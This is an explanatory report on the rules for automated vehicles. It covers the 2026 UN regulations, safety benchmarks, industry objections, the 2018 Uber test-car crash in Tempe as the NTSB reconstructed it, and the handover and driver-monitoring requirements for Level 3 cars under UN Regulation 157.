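According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the new UN rules rely on this kind of argument instead of a single performance figure for every car. The European Union had already given the reason in its own rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex. It considered automated driving systems too complex to judge by performance tests alone, so the maker must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk and have a safety management system.

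Under the January draft, an authority would audit the safety management system and assess the test environments and the safety case. It could also run its own tests to confirm the maker's results, if the country chose to include such tests.

An audit can show that a company has procedures more easily than it can show that they work. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposed changes to the guidance for auditors. One would remove a sentence that expects makers to develop and maintain competence through structured training, and substitute one about "the existence and maintenance" of training plans. An auditor can check a training plan in an afternoon, but would need much longer to find out whether a junior engineer would dare to delay a release.

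The two texts become law in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members generally check a vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The regulation is not yet in force. United Nations (2026) sent member countries the official notice on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth object within six months, so it can take effect around 30 January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month.

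Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars and the government checks them afterwards. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country may adopt all or part of such a regulation, and that a country that cannot adopt it must notify the forum in writing and say why. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China is already preparing national rules based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

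The first applications under Regulation No. 185 may arrive before the authorities agree on how to interpret it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the forum will consider the joint guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, at least a month after the regulation could take effect.

Even basic definitions are still under discussion. In May 2026 an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed that the draft rules should count animals as "other road users". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that the experts left the question for a later meeting.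 The answer could affect which scenarios a maker has to test.

### How good is a "competent and careful" driver?

The UN benchmark, a competent and careful human driver, is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault in a crash, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone who answered their consultation wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

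The British government prefers the first standard. It argues in *Automated vehicles* that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding more than the UN rules would delay cars that could save lives. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that automated cars could meet this one.

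A higher safety standard also takes more driving to demonstrate. Alcohol plays a part in about 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, according to figures that Kalra and Paddock cite. If all those crashes disappeared and people drove just as far, the human death rate would fall to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need to drive roughly 470 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe, compared with 275 million at the actual death rate. This is a rough estimate, because some of those crashes would have happened without alcohol.

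The rules do not provide a crash rate for the competent and careful driver. A British proposal of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have makers explain how they apply the idea. A maker could compare the car with a model or dataset that represents a good driver, or check whether the car behaves as a good driver would. In a later version of the guidance, neither approach is presumed to be better.

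Britain has chosen to assess how automated cars behave on the road. The government's draft principles cover control of the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Britain's driving-test agency has worked with the vehicle-approval authority to adapt driving examiners' assessment framework for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

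People find it easy to understand the idea of judging an automated car by how it behaves on the road. In six workshops for the British government, members of the public readily described good driving in terms of behaviour and rarely mentioned crash statistics. The government also reasons that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated cars as a group will be as safe as such drivers.

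A short driving test may not be enough to show that an automated car is safe. It works for people because someone who can handle one situation can usually handle similar ones. An examiner who sees a learner stop for a pedestrian in a blue coat need not repeat the test with a pedestrian in a red coat. A neural network might recognise ordinary lorries perfectly and miss one lying on its side, so good behaviour on a test route is weaker evidence of how the car will drive elsewhere than it is for a person. Assessors would have to test many more situations than they do for a learner, or combine the driving test with crash data.

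The British principles also do not cover the moment when a Level 3 car hands control back to a person, which the government plans to address in other rules. A car could drive as well as an examiner for an hour and still be dangerous if it gave the fallback driver too little time to take over.

### What the US industry objects to

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported ratifying the global regulation in its February 2026 letter, because common rules would make it easier to sell American technology abroad. Its objections are about how the United States would apply the rules. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can check for itself whether a car complies.

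The letter mainly objects that the draft compared cars with a competent and careful driver but gave no measurable baseline. It quotes NHTSA's acknowledgement that the data, methods and metrics for such standards do not yet exist. It suggests relying for now on another principle in the draft, the absence of unreasonable risk. That principle has the same problem, because nobody has put a number on unreasonable risk.

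The group also objects that the duty to test scenarios has no clear limit, which creates an "infinite test space". The draft required makers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations but did not specify how many are enough or how to decide what is foreseeable. A careful maker could spend years on situations that a competitor ignores, and both might claim to comply. A fixed list would be fairer in that respect, but makers could design their cars to pass the listed tests, and the cars would still encounter unlisted situations on the road.

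The group found some of the draft's requirements too absolute. One was that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions", which the group considered impossible to guarantee when sensors can become blocked and other people behave unpredictably. Another was that cars must obey traffic rules. In the United States, state and local authorities write those rules, and many of the rules call for judgement.

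The group's broadest objection is that the draft regulated how companies work instead of how their cars perform. The simulation rules even covered the qualifications of individual employees. In its letter, the group argues that a process depends on the people who carry it out and cannot guarantee a minimum level of safety. The group also claims that no country currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in as much depth as the draft called for. If so, approval could mean little more than checking that the maker's documents are complete.

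Regulators rely on processes because they have no sufficient performance test. An authority can measure a car's stopping distance and apply the result to every car of that type, but it cannot stage every situation an automated car may meet. It therefore also examines how the maker looks for dangerous situations and corrects its mistakes. The industry letter partly supports this reasoning, calling the safety case a valuable tool and saying that it, rather than the safety management system, should be "the meaningful proof of safety".

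The industry's complaint about the baseline is the hardest to answer. Without an agreed measure, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car, and a maker could choose the comparison that suits it best. Regulators argue that they should act anyway because they have to decide about cars that are ready for sale now. If they waited for a reliable measure, they would have to either keep those cars off the road or let each country judge them by its own rules.

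### What happens after release?

Customers' driving will eventually provide evidence that test fleets cannot. If 100,000 cars each cover 3,000 miles a year with a motorway feature engaged, they will drive 300 million miles a year, more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. The maker and the authorities can then compare serious crashes with the predictions in the safety case. Meanwhile, the people in and around those cars bear the risk. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, likewise describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

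Monitoring works best when it tests the assumptions behind the original decision. TRL, a British transport research organisation, proposed that the regulator set minimum monitoring requirements before release and that the maker add any others needed to check the arguments in its own safety case. In the cut-in example, the maker would count dangerous cut-ins on customers' journeys and compare the rate with its estimate of one every 10,000 miles. It could then discover that the estimate was wrong before anyone had a serious crash.

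Someone has to decide which incidents are worth reporting. The January draft included injuries that needed medical attention and damage that required a tow truck. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the first threshold could cover a person who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage, and the second could cover a minor knock to a sensor, which can leave an automated car unable to drive. It wants the same thresholds as NHTSA's existing order on crash reporting, which makers already follow. Higher thresholds would reduce the paperwork, but they could also exclude small incidents that give early warning of a serious fault.

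The errors that matter most at Level 3 may go unreported. If the system fails to detect an obstacle and the driver happens to look up and steer around it, there is no crash and no takeover request. The maker can learn about the failure only if it records unprompted takeovers and someone examines what the system had detected.

In Britain, the government must assess the performance of the self-driving fleet every year, and it can enforce the rules against companies whose cars fall short. In the United States, a maker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA, recall the cars and repair them free of charge. For a software fault, the repair may be an update that the cars download.

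An update can correct an error in every car at once, but it can introduce a new one just as quickly. It also changes the system that the maker tested, so engineers have to decide which of the old evidence still applies. The industry group wants to avoid full recertification each time a maker slightly changes the operational design domain (ODD). That is reasonable when a maker adds a few miles of similar motorway. Retraining a network requires more caution, because training it to recognise overturned trailers could make it worse at recognising something else, and engineers would have to repeat earlier tests to find out. If people are at risk before the update is ready, the maker can restrict the feature to fewer roads or switch it off.

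## What happened when test drivers were the safety net?

A company has to test its system on public roads before anyone knows whether it is safe enough, so it puts a test driver behind the wheel to correct the system's mistakes. This arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. The fullest public account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

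### What the job involves

A test driver has to watch the road and the car the whole time. Uber told its test drivers to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal so they could take over quickly. They also had to log anything unusual by tapping a tablet on the dashboard.

The test drivers trained for at least three weeks. Trainees learned the company's rules in a classroom and practised emergencies on a closed course, where motorised dummies played pedestrians. After a written test and a driving test, they spent a week with a mentor at their home base. Once qualified, they could drive for up to ten hours, with a break after at most four and a half. A camera in the cabin filmed them.

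Uber's car sounded an alert in some cases, such as when it was about to leave its mapped area or had detected a fault in itself. A Level 3 driver may look away until such an alert, but the test driver also had to watch for failures that triggered no alert.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside and logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made logging simpler and having one person per car let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

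### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in one of Uber's modified Volvos, on her second lap of an 11-mile test route. Shortly before ten o'clock, when the automated driving system (ADS) had been driving for 19 minutes, Elaine Herzberg, 49, began pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

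The NTSB reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | The software's label for Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and travelling along the next lane by turns |
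| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But each time the software changed its label for her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay still or, once a label had lasted a moment, follow her lane like any other vehicle.

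The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have expected her to cross there, because Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its test drivers told investigators that they met people crossing this way, and its training course prepared them for it.

### Why the car did not brake

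Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. They therefore set special rules for emergencies, which they defined as situations that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the car held off braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and the test driver had a chance to act, but it did not alert the driver when this second began. It then braked firmly only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

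Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented this crash. If braking can increase by only 5 m/s² each second, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had 1.2 seconds left. Uber later removed the delay and let braking increase by up to 20 m/s² each second, which shortens the build-up to 0.35 seconds.

The Volvo also came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled it whenever the ADS was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

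Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain got a similar result on a closed course, using a dummy with a bicycle. Uber's engineers worked with Volvo to solve both technical problems before Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with the emergency braking left on.

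### What the test driver was doing

Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap earlier on the stretch of road where the crash happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

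Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said instead that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone on her knee. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, and on either account she was looking at a phone instead of the road.

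An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. Investigators who visited the road at night found it much brighter than it looks in the dashboard video, where Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and expected to find someone there, so the test overstates how far away a driver would normally have seen Herzberg.

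The NTSB made a stricter estimate. It assumed that a driver would not look for pedestrians until the road straightened, 243 feet and 3.9 seconds before the impact, and calculated that the driver then had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking. That figure looks cautious, because the car needed only about 70 feet to stop at the braking force police measured, which leaves nearly 2.7 seconds.

### What the company had failed to do

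The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its test drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their tendency to relax when automation works well. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while drugs impaired her judgement, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing causes. These findings do not assign legal blame.

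Uber could check cabin footage for test drivers using phones, but supervisors seldom did, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 test drivers breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. More drivers probably broke the rule, since supervisors checked so rarely. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving. She had no reprimands and had received a performance award.

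Uber's testing division also had no safety department. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

The NTSB concluded that removing the second person had made the remaining test driver's job harder and taken away a safeguard. A colleague might also have missed Herzberg, since that person would have spent part of the trip looking at a laptop. But Vasquez would have found it much harder to stream television for 40 minutes with a colleague in the next seat.

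The agency's ranking of the causes fits poorly with its own account of human attention. The agency called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of working with reliable automation, and found that people are very poor at monitoring such systems. Vasquez knew the phone rule and broke it, but if such lapses are typical, a company that relies on one person whom nobody checks should expect them. The agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

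### What prosecutors and the court decided

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her letter. Meyer (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme.

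Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out alone. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", NHPR reported.

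The criminal outcome was more one-sided than the safety findings. The test driver was convicted, but the company that had removed her colleague from the car and disabled its emergency braking faced no criminal charge.

### How test driving changed, and what the counts can show

When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also fitted a camera system that chimes if the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The old camera only recorded video that someone might watch later. At first Uber tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph.

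In July 2018, Pennsylvania issued guidance that requires developers testing above 25 mph to either put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone test driver extra training. All the developers testing there in 2019 used two people. Arizona had added no requirements by then, so another company could still have tested in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

California requires developers to train their test drivers, report crashes, and report each year how often their cars had *disengagements*, in which the test driver or the system itself ends automated driving. The NTSB noted a criticism that this count may not reliably show how often a car needs help. A cautious developer whose system hands over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements, and a developer can lower its count by making the system carry on for longer in difficult situations, which may be more dangerous.

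Vasquez's last trip included two disengagements. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the ADS was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The second came when she grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. A disengagement total counts both equally and leaves out all the time she spent looking down. It also leaves out hazards that a driver misses but that turn out to be harmless, so disengagement reports are poor evidence of how well test drivers pay attention.

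Crash counts have a similar weakness. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and we can learn little from those about whether the test driver was watching. In one of the other four, the test driver swerved away from an oncoming car and hit a parked one, so taking over can itself cause a crash.

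Some robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. California requires companies testing cars with nobody inside to monitor them remotely at all times. CNA's *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because a software fault could let them enter a closed motorway construction zone and keep driving. An attentive test driver could have stopped at the edge of the zone. Waymo also suspended driverless motorway rides after two traffic incidents led California regulators to step in, according to *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026).

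### Does Tempe tell us anything about Level 3?

Vasquez was a trained, paid test driver with a camera pointed at her, and she still did not stay attentive. But she failed at a task that Level 3 does not give to the customer. She had to watch an uneventful road for hours and notice an error without a warning. A Level 3 driver has to respond to a takeover request, and Vasquez had done something similar within three seconds on the same trip. Her failure therefore does not show that an ordinary customer would fail as a Level 3 fallback driver.

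That earlier handover is weak evidence in favour of Level 3, though. It was a single event, and Vasquez was a trained test driver who knew the system and was supposed to have her hands near the wheel. Taking the wheel in three seconds also does not prove a driver has understood the traffic.

The crash is more informative about silent failures. If a Level 3 car lost track of a pedestrian in the same way, the driver might not be asked to take over until the last fraction of a second, and could be watching television until then, as the manufacturer allows. A finished product should make such errors much less often than Uber's prototype did. For the remaining errors, the car needs a safeguard other than the driver, such as the independent emergency braking that Uber had switched off.

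## What happens when a Level 3 car asks the driver to take over?

When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, it usually keeps driving briefly while the fallback driver puts down a phone or a book, looks up, works out what the traffic is doing and takes the wheel. If nobody takes the wheel, the car stops itself. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for this handover, and calls the request a "transition demand" and the automated stop a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It covers systems that drive on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

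The first version took effect on 22 January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. At that speed they were useful mainly in traffic jams. In June 2022, the vehicle regulations forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes (UNECE, *UN R157*, 2022). The amendment took effect in January 2023. Systems may operate above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during an automated stop and its sensors reach far enough ahead.

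Normally the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins an automated stop. During the stop it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², which is firm but much gentler than an emergency stop. The table shows how far a car travels if it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that limit. The last column gives the minimum distance at which the sensors must reliably detect something ahead.

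| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | about 350 m | about 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 525 m | 150 m |

### What makes the car ask?

Some requests are for *planned events*, which can be predicted in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route. The car must make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, it must do so at least 525 m before the exit if it doesn't slow down during the ten seconds. A maker can give the driver much more notice, because the exit is part of the route from the start of the journey.

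An *unplanned event* is one that the system cannot predict, although its designers expect such events to happen. Examples in the United Nations regulation include roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the event, however close the event is.

The ten-second rule therefore doesn't guarantee ten seconds of clear road. A car at 130 km/h covers its minimum sensor range in about four seconds. If it detects a fallen load 150 m ahead, a driver who needs eight seconds to take over will be too late, so the system has to respond without the driver. The regulation requires the system to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any operating speed. Braking from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² takes about 130 m, which leaves 20 m, or roughly half a second, for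 the system to react. On a slippery road, it has to drive more slowly to be able to stop in time.

When the car has to brake at 5 m/s² or harder to prevent a collision, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre. It can brake at full force and may also swerve. Unlike Uber's test software in Tempe, it doesn't delay braking to give the driver a chance to act. But a silent failure, such as overlooking the fallen load, would trigger neither this manoeuvre nor a takeover request.

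The system must also immediately ask the driver to take over when it detects a failure that stops it from meeting the regulation. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, failing brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may begin an automated stop immediately and brake harder than 4 m/s². The driver may therefore have the least time to prepare when the car is hardest to control. The manufacturer must declare which failures can trigger this immediate stop.

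The driver can trigger a takeover request too, by leaving the seat for more than a second, unbuckling the belt, pressing a pedal or switching on the indicator. The car must also issue one after a collision if traffic law requires a response.

### One handover, second by second

A driver might be watching a film on the dashboard screen while the car drives at 95 km/h. New roadworks, missing from the car's map, have removed the lane markings ahead. The car can still follow the vehicle in front for a while, but the system detects that it is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD).

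| Time after the request | What the car does | What the driver has to do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and stops the film | Notice the signal and leave the film | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent, with a vibration or another signal the driver can feel | Look up and understand the traffic | 106 m |
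| Until at least 10 s | Keeps steering and controlling its speed; may slow down | Take the wheel, decide what to do and do it | 264 m |
| From 10 s | May begin the automated stop, with the hazard lamps on and a more urgent signal | Take over during the stop, if still able to | 264 m onwards |
| About 17 s | Stands still, if it began braking at 10 s and braked at 4 m/s² | Drive away or get help | about 350 m |

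The steps in taking over overlap, and drivers may reach for the wheel before they understand why the car is asking them to take over. The car has to show that the driver should take over, but the regulation makes explanatory text optional. A driver who sees only the picture of hands on a wheel must work out from the road whether the problem is the missing markings, a fault or a police car behind.

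Stopping the film removes one distraction, but the rule applies only to the car's own displays. A driver working on a laptop still has to close it and find somewhere to put it, and a driver holding a hot drink may spend several of the ten seconds looking for the cup holder.

The system must control the wipers, demister and lights so that the driver can see out when taking over. Even with a clear windscreen, the driver has to notice things that someone already driving would know about, such as a motorcycle in the next lane or a lorry that has been closing from behind for the past minute. Putting both hands on the wheel takes much less time than this, so a quick takeover can still be a poor one. The next section covers researchers' measurements of takeover speed and quality.

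During the ten seconds, the car may slow down to keep the situation safe, but it should not stop unless it has to, for example because something is blocking the lane. Slowing down gives the driver more time before the roadworks. It also makes the car an obstacle to faster traffic, so a maker cannot simply make up for short notice by braking hard at every request.

### How does the driver take control?

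The car needs a dedicated control for switching the system off. The control must be hard to press by accident, and the driver must be steering when the system switches off, which can be achieved by putting the control on the steering wheel, for example. The driver can also take over by turning the wheel firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while holding it. Under the United Nations regulation, once the car has issued a takeover request, the driver can also take over by taking hold of the wheel while the car confirms that the driver is attentive.

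Pressing only the brake can slow the car, but the system keeps steering and issues a takeover request. A driver who looks up in alarm may brake before reaching for the wheel, and if the pedal switched everything off, nobody would be steering in the meantime.

The car can also limit or delay the driver's attempt to take over. The force and time needed to override the steering depend on how attentive the driver appears, so a knock from an elbow is less likely to switch off the system. If the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or block that input. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay the handover until the danger has passed.

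These exceptions help when a startled driver steers towards a car alongside, but they could do harm if the system has misread the road. For example, if it mistakes a patch of spray for a vehicle in the next lane, the car might resist a driver who rightly steers that way to avoid a real obstacle. The maker has to justify to the testing body its thresholds for overriding the steering, but the regulation doesn't set a number for them.

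After the takeover, the car must not switch automatically to a Level 2 function that continues to steer or control the speed. Otherwise the driver might think the car was still driving, or might take over too little of the driving. The car can reduce its steering support gradually to let the driver get used to the wheel, and safety systems such as automatic emergency braking must stay on. The UN expert group's list of existing rules to amend or improve includes those on switching off the ADS and on moving from automated driving to driver assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

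### How does the car know that a driver is available?

A takeover request is useful only if someone is there to respond, so a Level 3 car has to monitor the driver before it makes one. It uses simple sensors in the seat and belt and also tracks what the driver is doing, often with a driver-facing camera.

| What the car measures | What it infers | How the inference can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the seat | Someone is sitting there | The person may be asleep |
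| A closed belt buckle | The driver is wearing the belt | The belt may run behind the person's back |
| Blinking and eye closure | The driver is awake | An awake driver may be absorbed in a game |
| Head and eye direction | The driver is looking at the road | The driver may be looking without taking much in |
| Movement or use of the controls | The driver is conscious and able to respond | The movement may have nothing to do with driving |

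The United Nations regulation requires at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. If the car detects fewer than two, it must warn the driver immediately. If the driver doesn't respond correctly within 15 seconds of the warning, the car must issue a takeover request.

These limits can add up to 55 seconds of driving with nobody able to take over, which is almost 2 km at 130 km/h. Suppose both signs appear just before the driver faints, and the system takes the full 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable. It then warns for 15 seconds, issues a request and waits another ten before beginning to stop. The car would still be driving itself throughout, but the danger is that it might need the driver during that time. A good system would detect closed eyes much sooner.

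The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) says that cameras' performance varies with the light and that glasses can interfere with them. Requiring a second sign helps when one measure fails, but not if both rely on the same camera and low sun dazzles it. The Alliance also warns that state privacy laws in the United States could restrict how makers collect, use and store data such as where a driver is looking.

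A more basic difficulty is that a driver can be awake and seated without being ready to drive. Someone answering a difficult work email is in the seat, wearing the belt, blinking normally and moving, so the car can correctly classify them as available. But they may not know which lanes are free, or be able to stop writing mid-sentence and steer through roadworks four seconds later.

The regulation partly accounts for the difference by requiring the car to check attentiveness separately when the driver takes hold of the wheel. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking in the rear-view mirrors, or have their head turned mainly towards the driving task. Carmakers may use other signs if they can show these are equally safe. The check can stop the car from handing control to somebody who grabs the wheel while still reading a message.

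The car cannot establish that the driver has understood the scene. A driver who looked up half a second ago and one who has watched the traffic for the past minute may both be facing the road. The car could require a longer look before handing over, but that would use up time the driver might need to steer. Makers therefore have to choose between having the car hand over early to someone who may not understand the situation and having it keep driving when the system may be close to its limits.

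### What if nobody takes over?

The car may then begin the automated stop. It switches on the hazard lamps, keeps warning the driver and looks for the least risky place available to stop. This could be the hard shoulder, an emergency refuge, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in. The driver can still take over at any point.

Moving to the shoulder is itself risky. Under the United Nations regulation, the car must signal before it changes lanes and must normally wait until three seconds after the stop begins. It can start sooner if, for example, the shoulder is about to end. The car should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s², compared with a limit of 3.0 m/s² for an ordinary lane change. When it moves towards a slower lane or the shoulder, a gap of only half a second is acceptable. Other drivers may have to brake harder and accept less room so that the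 car doesn't end up stopped in fast traffic.

Even a car that can change lanes may have to stop in its current lane. The shoulder may be missing or full of emergency vehicles, or the fault that caused the stop may have disabled a rear sensor. If the shoulder is narrow, the car may stop with part of its body still in the lane.

A car stopped in a live lane is dangerous mainly because vehicles approaching from behind may hit it. The driver immediately behind sees the hazard lamps and has time to slow down, because the car takes nine seconds to brake from 130 km/h at 4 m/s². Drivers who arrive a minute later do not get that warning. One of them might be following a lorry at 130 km/h when it swerves to reveal the stopped car 100 m ahead. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs about 163 m to stop, so it hits the stationary car at nearly 100 km/h. At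 60 km/h, the same driver would need only 48 m and would stop in time.

Because the speed limit rose, an automated stop can now leave a car stationary in its lane on a fast motorway. Cars in a traffic jam stop every few minutes anyway, but on a fast motorway the stopped car may be the only stationary vehicle. Its occupants face further danger if they get out, as do people who stop to help them.

An automated stop is probably better than driving on if the driver has had a stroke and the system can no longer follow the road. But it is a poor substitute for a driver who could have steered around roadworks and continued the journey. A system that often had to stop this way would create new hazards even if every stop went as designed.

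Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and leaves the hazard lamps flashing. Only the driver can then move the car, and they must restart it before using the system again. This prevents someone from repeatedly ignoring takeover requests and letting the car continue after each stop, but a driver who has just woken up may have to pull away into fast traffic.

### What does the car record?

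Investigators need to know whether the person or the system was driving at each moment, so every Level 3 car must have a recorder for automated driving. Under the United Nations regulation, it logs when the system switches on or off, issues a takeover request, begins an automated stop, or detects a collision or severe failure. It must also log the reason for each takeover request, such as a planned event or an unavailable driver. Investigators must be able to retrieve the records after a serious crash, although national law determines who may see them.

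The records are not precise enough for timing a handover, because each time stamp may be wrong by up to one second in either direction. If the log shows that a driver took over six seconds after a request, the true time could be anywhere from four to eight seconds. A driver who took four seconds might have responded to the first signal alone, but one who took eight would have had the more insistent warning for at least four seconds.

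The required list also doesn't include where the driver was looking or what the driver was doing before the request. A maker may record more, but the minimum logs from two crashes could be identical even if one driver had been watching the road and the other reading. The logs would show the takeover request and the driver's response, but not whether the driver had understood the traffic.

### What changes under the 2026 UN rules?

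The newer UN rules, which cover automated driving systems in general, distinguish features that need a fallback driver (*ADSF-1*) from those that don't (*ADSF-2*), according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle-security technology. Level 3 features are ADSF-1. Before handing over control, such a feature must check that the fallback driver is ready. If nobody is available or the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, which AUTOCRYPT describes as a safe and controlled state.

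The January 2026 draft called for continuous checks on whether the fallback driver was "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the principle but says the draft didn't define either term clearly enough for manufacturers to apply it consistently. The Alliance takes "awake" to mean not sleeping, and "correctly seated" to mean neither reclined nor too far from the controls.

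The complaint is fair, because one maker might accept a seat tilted well back for watching a film while another might issue a warning, and the draft would give an assessor little basis for choosing between them. Drowsiness raises the same problem, since a person can drift in and out of sleep for seconds at a time. An exact seat angle or limit on eye closure would make the check consistent, but the person answering the email would still pass it.

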